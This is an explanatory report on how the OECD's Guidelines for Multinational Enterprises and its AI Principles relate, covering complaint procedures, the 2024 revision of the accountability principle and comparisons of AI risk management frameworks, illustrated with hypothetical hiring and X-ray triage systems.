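# Responsible business conduct and the OECD AI Principles

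## The two OECD standards and the working parties responsible for them

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries that writes common standards for economic policy. Two of its standards apply to companies that build, sell or use artificial intelligence (AI). The Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct (the MNE Guidelines) date from 1976 and cover company conduct in general, from human rights to taxation. The Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence, which contains the AI Principles, was adopted in 2019. Both are voluntary for companies. Different committees are responsible for them, and in the early 2020s their officials began working out together what companies should do about harm from AI.

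### The MNE Guidelines

Responsible business conduct (RBC) is the OECD's term for what governments expect of companies, which is to contribute to sustainable development and to avoid or address harm connected with their business. The 2023 edition of the MNE Guidelines (OECD, 2023) sets out these expectations in eleven chapters, on subjects such as employment, the environment, bribery and consumer interests. By June 2023, 51 governments had adhered to the Guidelines: the 38 OECD members and 13 others, including Brazil, Egypt and Ukraine. The Guidelines do not precisely define a multinational enterprise, but they apply to both parent companies and local subsidiaries. Domestic companies face the same expectations where relevant, and small firms should follow the Guidelines as far as they can.

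The Guidelines are not legally binding on companies, although national law may regulate some of the same matters, and obeying that law comes first. Adhering governments, by contrast, make a binding commitment to further the Guidelines' effectiveness in the text from the June 2023 ministerial meeting (OECD, 2023). A separate Decision of the OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, requires each of them to set up and fund a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies.

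The Guidelines mainly expect a company to carry out due diligence, a continuing effort to find and deal with the harm it is involved in. RBC documents call such harm an "adverse impact". They use "risk" to mean a potential adverse impact on people, the environment or society, whereas in corporate risk management the word usually means a danger to the company itself. The OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI of February 2026 (the 2026 Guidance) lists six steps: a company embeds responsible conduct in its policies and management systems, identifies and assesses adverse impacts, stops, prevents or mitigates them, tracks the results, communicates how it has addressed them, and provides or co-operates in remedy where appropriate.

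This duty extends beyond the company's own operations to its business relationships, such as those with suppliers, customers and investees. Suppose a German firm sells a hiring tool, and a customer in Kenya uses it in a way that screens out women. If the German firm caused or contributed to the discrimination, it should help to remedy it. If the firm is linked to the discrimination only through the customer's use of its product, it should still try to prevent or mitigate the harm, but the customer's responsibility does not shift to the firm.

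The 2023 update made explicit that all this applies to technology. Under chapter IX, on science, technology and innovation, companies should carry out due diligence on the adverse impacts of developing, financing, selling, licensing, trading and using technology, including gathering and using data. According to the OECD commentary on the chapter, a company should consider how others will use its product, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. The German vendor therefore could not simply answer that its customer had set the tool up badly. Much of the chapter covers subjects other than AI harm, such as technology transfer, local research, data sharing and an open internet.

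The AI Principles appear in the commentary, which encourages companies that develop new technology to consider OECD standards on AI and neurotechnology, including the Recommendation on AI. Governments adopted the chapter itself, while the Investment Committee, the OECD body in charge of the Guidelines, approved the commentary. Due diligence on technology is therefore part of the Guidelines proper, while the AI Principles are only recommended in the commentary. Ingrams, writing from a civil society perspective in *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines sets Stronger Standards for Companies*, judged that most of the changes strengthened the standards for companies but that the expectations of governments remained weak.

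### The AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The Council updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised it more broadly in May 2024, with generative AI in mind. The Recommendation contains five principles: inclusive growth and well-being; respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on research, the wider AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation.

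The AI Principles are addressed first to the governments that adhere to them. The Council also calls on "AI actors" to put the principles into practice according to their roles. An AI actor is anyone who plays an active role in the life of an AI system, including those who deploy or operate it. The MNE Guidelines cover a slightly different set of companies. For example, chapter IX of the Guidelines explicitly covers the financing of technology, but a bank that lends to an AI developer is not clearly an AI actor.

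An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, even on governments, but it carries a political commitment, and adherents are expected to do their best to follow it. The main institutional difference between the two standards is that the AI Principles have no counterpart to the Decision that obliges governments to run NCPs.

### Complaints and reports

The Digital Policy Committee, through its Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), follows up on the AI Principles by reporting to the Council on the Recommendation's implementation, dissemination and continued relevance. It must report by May 2029, within five years of the latest revision, and at least every ten years after that. Its 2024 report found the Recommendation still relevant but in need of updating, which led to the May 2024 revision. These reports help keep the standard current, but a job applicant turned down by a biased system cannot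 initiate one or obtain a decision on her case through it.

The 2026 Guidance explains that any individual or organisation can bring a case under the MNE Guidelines about a company's operations anywhere in the world. The case, which the Guidelines call a "specific instance", goes to the National Contact Point (NCP) of a country where the company operates or is based. The OECD procedures divide a case into five stages.

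1. *Coordination.* If several countries are involved, their NCPs choose a lead within two months. Usually it is the NCP of the country where the problem arose. Kenya was not an adherent as of June 2023, so in the invented case the German NCP would have to act, and might make enquiries through German diplomats.
2. *Initial assessment.* The NCP takes about three months to decide whether the issue merits further examination. It considers who is complaining and what interest they have in the matter, whether credible information supports the complaint, whether the company's activities seem connected with the problem, and whether court cases or other proceedings limit what it can do.
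3. *Good offices.* If the NCP accepts the case, it offers the parties a forum for dialogue and, where both agree, mediation or conciliation. This stage has no fixed length.
4. *Conclusion.* Within three months of the end of the procedure the NCP should publish a final statement, whether or not the parties have reached agreement. An NCP that turns a case down at the second stage also publishes its reasons.
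5. *Follow-up.* Where relevant, the NCP checks later what has become of the agreement or of its own recommendations.

The whole procedure should take 12 months, or 14 if the NCPs have to choose a lead, but it may take longer, for example when the issue arises outside the adhering countries.

If a company refuses to take part, the NCP still issues a statement, which normally names the parties, sets out the issues and includes recommendations where relevant. If national law and its own rules allow, the NCP may also state whether the company observed the Guidelines, but it need not. It cannot order compensation. The Investment Committee can clarify what the Guidelines mean, but the Council's Decision bars it from reaching conclusions about individual companies, and an NCP need not reopen a closed case after a clarification. Governments have wide latitude in how they set up their NCPs. One country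 may appoint a single senior official and another a panel that includes unions and business, so the same complaint may well fare differently from one country to the next. The Decision requires peer reviews, which are meant to limit these differences.

The commentary on the procedures says that OECD due diligence guidance is a useful resource for NCPs but is not intended to be the sole basis of a complaint. The 2026 Guidance lists NCPs among its users and mentions decisions on alleged violations of the MNE Guidelines. These statements are consistent if a complainant bases her case on the Guidelines themselves, for example on chapter IX or the human rights chapter, and cites the 2026 Guidance to show what adequate due diligence would have looked like. NCPs deal with the implementation of the Guidelines, so they consider a breach of an AI principle only if it also raises an issue under the Guidelines.

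### Two working parties and one expert group

The Working Party on Responsible Business Conduct (WPRBC) assists the Investment Committee with the MNE Guidelines. It sets the terms of the peer reviews, publishes an annual analysis of what NCPs do, confidentially advises NCPs that are unsure how to interpret the Guidelines, and prepares the Committee's clarifications.

AIGO is much younger. It belongs to the Digital Policy Committee, which until 2024 was the Committee on Digital Economy Policy. As the OECD (2024) terms of reference for its AI experts recount, the committee took an informal expert group on national AI policies and made it an official working party in early 2022; an OECD timeline gives the month as March. Its delegates, according to the OECD description of its mandate, are mainly national officials in charge of AI policy. (Some older material uses the abbreviation AIGO for a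 different body, the informal group of experts that prepared the ground for the AI Principles in 2018 and 2019.)

The digital committee was one of many OECD bodies that contributed to the 2023 update of the MNE Guidelines, and the preamble to the Recommendation on AI refers to OECD standards on responsible business conduct. But the detailed joint work began at a lower level, among the experts. OECD (2022) slides from March 2022 show one expert group on AI classification and risk and another on tools and accountability. By December, OECD (2022) slides show a single Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability. It grew to over 100 members from governments, large and small companies, civil society and workers' organisations. The page that sets out its plan lists Nozha Boujemaa of IKEA, Sebastian Hallensleben of the German technology association VDE and Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy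 Studies as co-chairs.

The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability* page sets out a five-step plan of work for the group. The experts would first map the main standards for AI risk management onto a common framework that the OECD published in 2023. They would then compare the standards' concepts and terms and look for gaps. Third, they would use the analysis to develop good practice on due diligence for responsible business conduct (RBC) in AI. Fourth, they would examine how well certification schemes align with the OECD's standards on RBC and on AI, and last, they would produce an online tool for comparing frameworks. The third step combines the two OECD standards and led to the 2026 Guidance.

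The two working parties needed a shared vocabulary because the terms "AI actor" and "business relationship" classify companies differently. They discussed a draft paper that mapped the relevant actors, issues and terms for RBC in AI. The date of that discussion is uncertain. A note in the 2026 Guidance gives November 2022, but it also describes the paper as a follow-up to a 2023 OECD report and gives its reference number as DSTI/CDEP/AIGO(2023)12. The bracketed number in OECD references is normally the year, as in C/MIN(2023)13 for the updated Guidelines of June 2023. "November 2022" is therefore probably a slip for November 2023, though delegates may have seen an early version in 2022 before the paper received its number. In either case, the discussion took place before the end of 2023.

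That was some months before the Council acted in May 2024, when ministers revised the AI Principles and wrote responsible business conduct into the accountability principle. They also instructed the Digital Policy Committee, through AIGO, to "develop and iterate further practical guidance" on the Recommendation, which gave official backing to work already under way. The instruction does not mention WPRBC, but the Decision on the Guidelines gave the Investment Committee its own standing mandate, which includes helping to identify and respond to risks of adverse impacts linked to particular products and sectors.

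The 2026 Guidance combines the two mandates. According to the OECD's introduction, the Digital Policy Committee, through AIGO, and the Investment Committee, through WPRBC, jointly oversaw the Guidance, which was based on the Expert Group's work. The committees' involvement was necessary because OECD expert groups are advisory and cannot issue official guidance. Four outside bodies reviewed the text. Business at OECD (BIAC) and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) take part in the work of both committees, so each could represent its members on the whole subject. Civil society was represented by both the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC), which works with the Digital Policy Committee, and OECD Watch, which works with the Investment Committee. The OECD reports that all its members, 17 partner governments and the European Union backed the Guidance.

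### The merger of 2024 and the period since February 2026

The OECD reorganised its AI work during the drafting. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a separate initiative that fifteen founding members launched in 2020, had its secretariat at the OECD under an expiring agreement. GPAI's members chose to merge with the OECD's AI work rather than move the secretariat elsewhere, and in July 2024 the OECD (2024) announced a partnership of 44 countries on an equal footing, under the GPAI name.

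AIGO survived the merger and kept its formal mandate from the Council. The concept note that GPAI (2024) approved in June 2024 refers to AIGO as a continuing working party in its passage on fees, and the 2026 Guidance still names it as one of the two overseers. GPAI's Plenary, where all member countries sit, became the partnership's main working body and can approve and release its reports and guidance. For the rest of 2024, the Slovak Republic, which chaired AIGO, was to co-chair the Plenary with India, and the members of AIGO's Bureau were to join the Steering Group that prepares the Plenary's decisions. The OECD's network of AI experts merged with GPAI's, and the note lists the group on risk and accountability among those affected. Most of the secretariat's money would come from the OECD's existing AI budget. AIGO therefore now shares its experts and budget with a larger partnership. The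 note is less clear about how the two divide new work.

The merger also made the two standards' memberships less alike. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* page now lists 46 countries and the European Union as GPAI members. Six of them (India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore) had not adhered to the MNE Guidelines as of June 2023, so they had no obligation to run an NCP. Egypt, Peru and Ukraine had that obligation but are not in GPAI. A government can therefore help shape the OECD's AI work without offering the complaint procedure that goes with the MNE Guidelines.

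Neither AIGO nor WPRBC appears to have published a plan for further joint work since the Guidance came out in February 2026. Existing signs point to separate work on AI policy and due diligence. In their summary statement from the February summit in India, the GPAI (2026) co-chairs commit the partnership in general terms to turning shared principles into practical tools. The OECD (2026) scheduled the first release of one such tool, an AI Policy Toolkit, for 2 June, but it is for governments, not companies. On due diligence, an OECD (2026) paper published in April and corrected in May follows the RBC steps and covers Korea's AI Basic Act. The fourth step of the Expert Group's plan, on certification schemes, would need both working parties because it measures the schemes against both sets of standards.

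## How the 2024 revision changed the accountability principle

The accountability principle (1.5) in the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI was a single sentence, under which AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles. Two practical duties, on traceability and risk management, were in principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety. The November 2023 revision changed neither principle. On 3 May 2024, ministers adopted the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which moved both duties to principle 1.5 and added that AI actors should "adopt responsible business conduct" to address risks related to AI systems.

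### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 1.5: for proper functioning and respect of the principles, depending on role, context and the state of the art | 1.5(a): the same |
| Traceability | 1.4(b): of datasets, processes and decisions, to allow analysis of a system's "outcomes" and responses to inquiry | 1.5(b): the same, but with "outputs" for "outcomes" |
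| Risk management | 1.4(c): systematic and continuous, at each phase of the lifecycle | 1.5(c): the same, with "ongoing" for "continuous" |
| Responsible business conduct | Not in the principles | 1.5(c): AI actors should adopt it to address AI risks |
| Co-operation | Not in 1.4 or 1.5 | 1.5(c): as appropriate, among AI actors and with suppliers, users and other stakeholders |
| Risks named | Privacy, digital security, safety, bias | Harmful bias; human rights, including safety, security and privacy; labour rights; intellectual property rights |

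Even the clauses that ministers moved out of principle 1.4 almost word for word changed in meaning. The traceability clause opens with "to this end", which in 2019 referred to making systems robust, secure and safe and now refers to accountability for all the principles. A developer should therefore keep records that would let someone investigate unfairness or a breach of privacy as well as a malfunction. Ministers replaced the moved clauses in 1.4 with two new provisions: people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm, and mechanisms should protect the integrity of information where technically feasible.

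The Digital Policy Committee explained the move in an OECD (2024) report to the Council dated 24 April. It wrote that work on accountability had made clear that traceability and risk management apply to every principle and every phase of a system's life. It supported adding responsible business conduct on the grounds that AI was spreading through the economy and that the addition was in line with the thinking of the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability. The committee also expected AI actors to need to co-operate more with the companies before and after them in the supply chain.

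Governments had practical reasons for wanting more detail. In a December 2023 questionnaire, some adherents told the committee that the principles were too general to turn easily into action. The committee also reported a call for practical help, including due diligence guidance on responsible business conduct in AI. It did not say how many governments made either point, and participation may have been low. Only 17 answered a question on the opportunities of generative AI and only seven answered one on its risks, when the Recommendation had 46 adherents.

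The revision kept the number of principles at five, so any account that gives seven is wrong. The committee's report refers to ten because that figure includes the five recommendations to governments.

### What principle 1.5 now requires

Four qualifiers limit the duties in 1.5, and the Recommendation defines none of them. An actor's *role* is presumably what it does during the system's life. For example, a developer can retrain a model, which its customer usually can't do. *Context* would cover where people use the system and how much harm an error does, which is little for film recommendations and a great deal for medical diagnosis. The *state of the art* limits the duty to what current methods allow, so the standard rises as methods improve.

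The fourth qualifier, *ability to act*, resembles what RBC documents call leverage, a company's ability to change the conduct of a business partner that causes harm. This qualifier appears only in the clause on risk management and RBC. Read literally, the text may excuse a company from managing a risk it cannot reduce, but the company remains accountable under 1.5(a) for the proper functioning of its system. The summary of the OECD's 2023 report *Advancing accountability in AI*, however, ties accountability itself to an actor's ability to act.

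The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* page describes accountability as an expectation that organisations will ensure their systems work properly and will demonstrate this, for example by documenting key decisions or allowing audits where justified. This is distinct from legal liability. Traceability provides the evidence. The change from "outcomes" to "outputs" probably just aligns the clause with the 2023 definition of an AI system, which uses "outputs", but read strictly it narrows the duty to cover, for example, the score a hiring tool gives a woman but not her rejection for the job.

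Risk management has to cover each phase of the lifecycle, which ministers redefined at the same time. The new definition expands the four phases of the 2019 version to seven, from planning to retirement. It explicitly includes adapting an existing model to a specific task, as a company does when it fine-tunes another firm's model. The committee considered the new definition clearer but the same in substance.

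The co-operation clause extends principle 1.5 to companies that may not be AI actors. The definition of "AI knowledge" includes data, code, models and know-how, so anyone who sells these is a supplier under the clause. "AI resources" has no definition, but the committee gave hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions as examples of the parties it had in mind. Principle 1.5 therefore covers a bank that lends to an AI developer, but only as a party with which the developer should co-operate.

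The new list of risks is longer and organised differently. It now gives safety, security and privacy as examples of human rights. Principle 1.2 already required AI actors to respect human rights and labour rights, and the 2024 revision also included them among the risks to manage systematically. The committee added intellectual property because of generative AI, and it narrowed "bias" to "harmful bias" to single out bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination or reinforces stereotypes. For example, a medical system that ranks smokers as more urgent cases is statistically biased without necessarily being unfair to anyone. The list does not mention the environment, although ministers added environmental sustainability to principle 1.1 in the same revision. Both lists are open-ended, so environmental harm is not excluded.

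### A developer, a data supplier and a hospital

Suppose a developer sells a system that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. The developer bought the training images from a data supplier, which had paid workers to label them. Too few of the images show women, and at one hospital the system repeatedly puts seriously ill women at the bottom of the queue.

Under the 2019 text, the developer was clearly an AI actor, so it should have managed the risk of bias from design onwards and kept records good enough to trace the errors back to the images. Collecting and processing data was part of the lifecycle, so a supplier that assembled the images for this system was probably an AI actor too, with the same duties within its role. A firm that only sold a ready-made archive might not have counted.

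Whether the hospital is an AI actor depends on what "deploy or operate" means. The OECD's 2026 Guidance explains that "deploy" in the AI Principles means making a system available for use, whereas a "deployer" in the European Union's AI Act is the organisation that uses the system. A hospital whose doctors only read the rankings is therefore closer to a user than to an AI actor. If the hospital runs and monitors the system itself, it arguably operates it and shares the duties in 1.4 and 1.5.

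The developer takes on the most new responsibilities under the 2024 text. It should now work with the supplier, where appropriate, to find out who is missing from the images. Because the listed risks include labour and intellectual property rights, the developer should also ask how much the labellers earned and whether the supplier had the right to sell the images. It needs reports of errors from the hospital, and under the revised Principle 1.4 there should be a way to override the ranking or withdraw the system.

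The data supplier and the hospital gain less from the revision. Both now appear in Principle 1.5, the first as a supplier of AI knowledge and the second as a user, but the duty to co-operate falls on AI actors. If neither company is an AI actor, the clause places no direct duty on them. The technology chapter of the MNE Guidelines sets clearer expectations for the data supplier, and for the hospital if it is a business to which the Guidelines apply.

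### Whether the phrase brings in the MNE Guidelines

The Council did not define "responsible business conduct" in the Recommendation. The phrase has a technical meaning at the OECD, though in ordinary English it could mean little more than behaving decently. The OECD had made the phrase more prominent eleven months earlier, in June 2023, when it issued Guidelines that Ingrams describes as "newly renamed" to include it in their title. An OECD (2024) press release listed the addition to 1.5 among the key elements of the revision.

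In the preamble, the Council replaced a 2019 list of nine named texts, including the MNE Guidelines and its privacy guidelines, with a general reference to OECD standards on privacy, digital security, consumer protection and responsible business conduct. Elsewhere the OECD uses "OECD RBC instruments" as a category that includes the MNE Guidelines, so the 2024 preamble still covers them. The general reference can also include standards missing from the old list, such as the 2018 Recommendation on due diligence, which the Council adopted almost a year before the AI Principles (OECD, 2018).

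The change does not affect the Guidelines themselves, which apply to companies whether or not another OECD text cites them. It does make them slightly harder to look up, because the 2019 preamble gave their reference number, but readers of the current text must already know which standards the phrase covers.

However, 1.5 should not be read as importing the Guidelines as a whole. It says AI actors should adopt RBC "to address risks related to AI systems", and much of the Guidelines has nothing to do with such risks. The taxation chapter is irrelevant to the X-ray system, though the competition chapter could matter for software that helps rival shops fix prices. If the three words "responsible business conduct" brought in all of the Guidelines, some governments would also have endorsed a long standard they had not joined. Malta and Singapore, two of the GPAI members outside the MNE Guidelines,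 had adhered to the Recommendation on AI by December 2023.

On the most plausible reading, which lies between these two, AI actors should apply the Guidelines' due diligence approach to the risks of their AI systems. The 2026 Guidance fits this reading, since the OECD wrote it to help companies implement both standards. But it cannot prove what ministers meant in 2024 because it was written later.

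The choice between readings matters most for people who have already been harmed. The committee explains accountability after a bad outcome as acting to ensure a better one in future. For the women at the hospital, that would mean correcting the system for the next patients. RBC due diligence also includes remedy. Principle 1.5 does not mention remedy, so the principle includes it only if "responsible business conduct" has its technical meaning.

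### Whether anyone could check the duty

There is a good case for the qualifiers, because a start-up with five employees cannot investigate its suppliers as a large cloud company can. A rule that treated them alike would be unfair and would probably be ignored. RBC standards are also flexible. According to the 2026 Guidance, due diligence should be proportionate to a company's size, its involvement in the harm and the severity of the harm. It is easier to use evidence to argue about these factors than about "context". For example, one can estimate how many women the X-ray system ranked wrongly and how badly the delay hurt them.

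Under 1.5, the company is the first to judge its own role and ability to act, and nobody is assigned to review its judgment. The developer might say that its contract with the hospital gives it no access to patient records, so it could not have known about the errors. That may be true, but the developer also negotiated the contract, and 1.5 does not specify whether it should have asked for access. The co-operation clause might have settled this, but it applies only "as appropriate".

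The OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, a post on the 2024 update, defends non-binding principles by arguing that governments can adapt them to national conditions at a manageable pace. That argument is reasonable for governments, but it does not help an auditor decide whether a company did enough.

Some of the duties are easier to check than others. An auditor can check whether the developer can produce records of its training data and design decisions, and whether it assessed risks at each phase. Judging the quality of those assessments is harder. "Adopt responsible business conduct" is too vague to check by itself, but an auditor can check it against the six steps of RBC due diligence, for example by asking whether the developer tracked the results of its fixes.

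### Interoperable governance in recommendation 2.3

Companies that sell AI in several countries also face several sets of rules, and ministers dealt with this in the part of the Recommendation addressed to governments. In the 2019 version of recommendation 2.3, on "an enabling policy environment for AI", governments were to help trustworthy systems move from research into use, consider controlled testing, and review their regulations. The 2024 heading adds "interoperable governance". Under a new sentence, governments should adopt approaches that focus on outcomes and leave flexibility in how to reach them, and should co-operate within and across jurisdictions to make their governance and policy environments interoperable.

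The committee considered the old heading so broad that it could have referred to many policies unrelated to AI. It used "interoperable" to mean that different governance frameworks should be compatible and able to address common problems, not that computer systems should be able to exchange data. The OECD wrote in its post on the update that countries' regulations "may be different but not conflicting".

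The X-ray developer would benefit if a bias assessment made for one country's regulator also counted towards another country's requirements. Recommendation 2.3 sets this aim for governments but gives them no method for comparing frameworks.

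## The 2023 reports and the common framework for AI risk management

The OECD worked out a method for comparing frameworks in 2023, a year before ministers added the aim. In February it reduced AI risk management to four parts, and in November it reported how well existing frameworks fit them. The method helps a company find related provisions in different frameworks. It is less reliable for deciding whether work done under one framework satisfies another, especially after someone has been harmed.

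### Define, assess, treat, govern

The OECD published *Advancing accountability in AI* on 23 February 2023, drawing on its 2018 due diligence guidance for RBC and on two outside frameworks. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a general standard that covers any kind of risk. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had come out a month earlier.

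The OECD used these to derive a "high-level AI risk management interoperability framework" (the interoperability framework). It is meant to let a company use work done under one framework to meet the expectations of another. Its four parts are easiest to follow using the hypothetical X-ray system.

In the *define* step, the developer describes the system, its purpose and the people it will affect, and decides which AI Principles matter at each phase of the system's life. By the end of this step, the developer should have criteria for judging risk, such as the largest acceptable gap between the error rates for women and men.

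To *assess* risks, the developer applies those criteria, looking for ways the ranking could go wrong and estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. The OECD wants this done for individuals, in aggregate and for society, because small risks can add up. For example, an error that delays one patient by an hour may delay thousands if it occurs at 200 hospitals. The result is a list of risks in order of importance.

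To *treat* the risks, the developer works through the list and responds to each one in proportion to its likelihood and scope, though some risk will usually remain. It might buy more images of women, have a radiologist check the scans at the bottom of the queue, or withdraw the system.

*Govern* supports the other steps. It covers building a culture of risk management, monitoring and reviewing the process, keeping records, and consulting and informing people. The OECD lists it last, but it has to run throughout the process.

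A company should go through all four parts at every phase of a system's life, from planning to operation, and use what it learns in one part to correct the others. Suppose the developer's original criteria covered only the overall error rate. The system passes, and a year later the hospital reports that seriously ill women keep ending up last. Monitoring has exposed a mistake in the definition, so the developer has to change its criteria as well as retrain the model. Otherwise, the next version could pass the same inadequate test.

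### The comparison of November 2023

Under the Expert Group's plan, the OECD next had to check whether other organisations' frameworks fit this outline. It planned to cover its own work and that of ISO, NIST, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the European Union and its standards bodies, the Council of Europe and UNESCO. It also saw national initiatives in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom as possibly relevant.

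Early results were available by July. In her slides, *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks*, Caira (2023) reported that the main frameworks generally fit the four parts and that most of the differences came under "govern". She took her examples of interoperability from data protection, where countries with different privacy laws try to let data cross borders without losing protection. By that standard, AI risk management frameworks can differ and still be interoperable.

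The full comparison, the OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management*, followed on 7 November 2023. It found that all the frameworks followed "a similar and sometimes functionally equivalent risk management process". The word "sometimes" matters because two companies can go through the same stages in the same order and still reach opposite decisions about the same product if they start with different ideas of what counts as a risk. The OECD also expected interoperability to lower the costs of compliance and enforcement, but the similarity of the processes does not show how much anyone would save.

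The OECD's *Steering AI's future* (2025) noted that frameworks may differ in their order of operations, intended audience, scope of risk and terminology. Differences in terminology are the least serious, because a company can learn to translate between the terms. The same early stage is called "define" in the interoperability framework, "identify" in RBC, "map" at NIST and "scoping" in ISO 31000. Differences in order are not much harder to handle. RBC due diligence begins with policies and management systems, which come in the last part of the interoperability framework.

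"Govern" probably accounts for most of the differences because it combines several tasks that other frameworks separate. RBC due diligence divides them among three steps: embedding responsible conduct in policies, tracking results and communicating about them. In the glossary of the 2026 Guidance, the OECD notes that monitoring is a distinct step in ISO 31000 but part of a broader governance step in NIST's framework.

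The following table combines the 2023 outline with the glossary and the cross-reference tables in the 2026 Guidance.

| Interoperability framework | NIST functions | ISO 31000 clauses | RBC due diligence steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Map | 6.3, scope, context and criteria | 2, identify |
| Assess | Measure, with parts of Map | 6.4, risk assessment | 2, assess and prioritise |
| Treat | Manage | 6.5, risk treatment | 3, cease, prevent and mitigate |
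| Govern | Govern, with parts of Measure and Manage | 5, framework; 6.6, monitoring and review; 6.7, recording and reporting | 1, embed; 4, track; 5, communicate |
| No clear equivalent | None listed | None listed | 6, remediation |

The NIST column is untidy because the OECD classified the "measure" function in two ways. Its glossary puts it under "assess", but its cross-reference tables list it only at step 4, tracking. Both choices are defensible, since a developer could calculate the X-ray system's error rate before it goes on sale, as part of the assessment, and again a year later, as part of tracking. Still, a developer that relied on the table for step 2 would not find NIST's provisions on measurement when it first needed them.

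Remediation could arguably go under "treat". The glossary heading for that term includes "remedy", but the working definition covers only ceasing, preventing and mitigating risk. The entry also refers to further discussion of "remedy", but the glossary has no entry for that word.

A shared process also doesn't settle how to measure the results. The OECD pointed out that there may not yet be agreed metrics for properties such as explainability, privacy and safety, and that certificates issued under different standards would also have to be interoperable. If a regulator in one country compared how often the X-ray system misses serious illness in women and in men, and a regulator in another compared how often it raises false alarms for each group, the developer could pass one test and fail the other.

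An alternative is for everyone to adopt the same standard. The OECD gives the example of gold, where the London Bullion Market Association, the Dubai Multi Commodities Centre, Borsa Istanbul and India's National Stock Exchange all require traders to show that they follow OECD standards on RBC. AI has no similar requirement, though some investors have leverage. In 2023 Norway's wealth fund, then worth 1.4 trillion dollars, announced that it would ask AI companies in its portfolio to demonstrate accountability, risk management and due diligence in line with both the AI Principles and the MNE Guidelines. The fund can press a company or sell its shares, but it cannot keep the company's products off the market the way an exchange can refuse gold.

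### Different meanings of risk

The most important mismatch is in the meaning of "risk". In RBC, "risk" means only potential harm to others, whereas ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect may be good or bad. NIST also includes both positive and negative effects, and its definition combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, describes the purpose of risk management as "the creation and protection of value", according to the OECD entry on the standard.

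Suppose a company saves €500,000 a year by using the hiring tool that screens out women, and expects discrimination claims to cost it €50,000 a year on average. If it considers only its own finances, it will see an expected gain of €450,000 a year and may decide not to fix the tool. Under RBC, the harm that matters is the women's loss of a fair chance at a job, and the company's savings do not reduce that harm.

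The approaches overlap. NIST's framework also covers effects on individuals, groups and society, so a company that follows it carefully should notice the rejected women. Under RBC, the OECD suggests that a company choosing how to mitigate a risk also consider the benefits of using the system, where relevant. The European Union's AI Act is closer to RBC on this point than ISO or NIST, because it defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, but it covers only harm to the public interests and fundamental rights that EU law protects.

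### Business relationships

The OECD glossary identifies the treatment of business relationships as the key difference between due diligence and other risk management. The MNE Guidelines and the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights explicitly cover these relationships, while the OECD says other frameworks concentrate on the organisation's own operations, products and services.

That account is a little unfair to NIST, whose framework has provisions on third-party software, data and supply chains. But these provisions mainly concern the problems a purchase can bring into the AI system. A developer could use them to find out that its X-ray images have unreliable labels, or that the seller had no right to the images, without asking whether the people who wrote the labels had earned enough to live on.

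A company's duties under RBC depend on whether it caused a harm, contributed to it or is only linked to it. An ordinary estimate of probability and severity does not settle which of these applies.

These relationships can extend to finance. The OECD mentions a complaint alleging that a Swiss bank failed to carry out the human rights due diligence expected under the MNE Guidelines in its relationship with a Chinese surveillance technology company. A bank that looked only at its own products might have checked only whether the client was profitable and the transaction legal.

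### Accepting or transferring a risk

Under NIST's framework, a company can respond to a risk by mitigating, avoiding, transferring or accepting it. Mitigating and avoiding risks fit RBC well. Transferring them does not, because a contract or an insurance policy can move the cost of harm to someone else without preventing the harm. If the hospital insures itself against claims over the X-ray system, the insurer may pay the legal bills, but the women will still get their diagnoses late.

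The OECD also cites a report that a large financial institution had lent money to a surveillance company and sold the loan at a loss after news that people were using the company's technology to spy on journalists and human rights defenders. Harm to other people had become a financial risk for the lender, so the two meanings of risk overlapped. Selling the loan dealt with the financial risk but did not by itself help the people being spied on.

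Acceptance is a harder case because a company that puts off a minor problem may look much like one that has accepted it. RBC does not require a company to fix everything at once, and the OECD even suggests setting thresholds for risk tolerance. But a company that has formally accepted a risk may never return to it, whereas under RBC a company should address lesser harms once it has dealt with the most significant ones, and it should be able to justify the order.

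The OECD nevertheless judges the actions under NIST's "manage" function "generally consistent" with its own recommendations. This is reasonable for most of them, such as setting priorities and monitoring results, but not for transferring risk. The glossary also defines "assess" broadly enough to include risks to the company itself. This makes the frameworks easier to align, but a company that has studied only its own legal exposure could claim to have made an assessment. The glossary guards against this by adopting the RBC definition of "risk", so readers need both entries to understand what an assessment must cover.

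### Remediation in the cross-reference tables

For each of the six due diligence steps, the OECD provides a table of related provisions in other frameworks. The tables for the first five steps have 15 to 18 entries each, while the table for step 6, remediation, has seven. The remediation table omits NIST, the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO's management standard for AI), Korea's AI Basic Act and the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

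Even seven is a generous count, because judging by their titles, only two of the entries are plainly about remedy: Article 12 of the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive and the relevant parts of the UN Guiding Principles. The entry for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) guide concerns communication with stakeholders, and the British one concerns assurance, meaning ways of checking that a system works as it should. For the EU's Digital Services Act, the table cites an article on terms and conditions, although the Act has separate articles on complaints to platforms and on out-of-court disputes.

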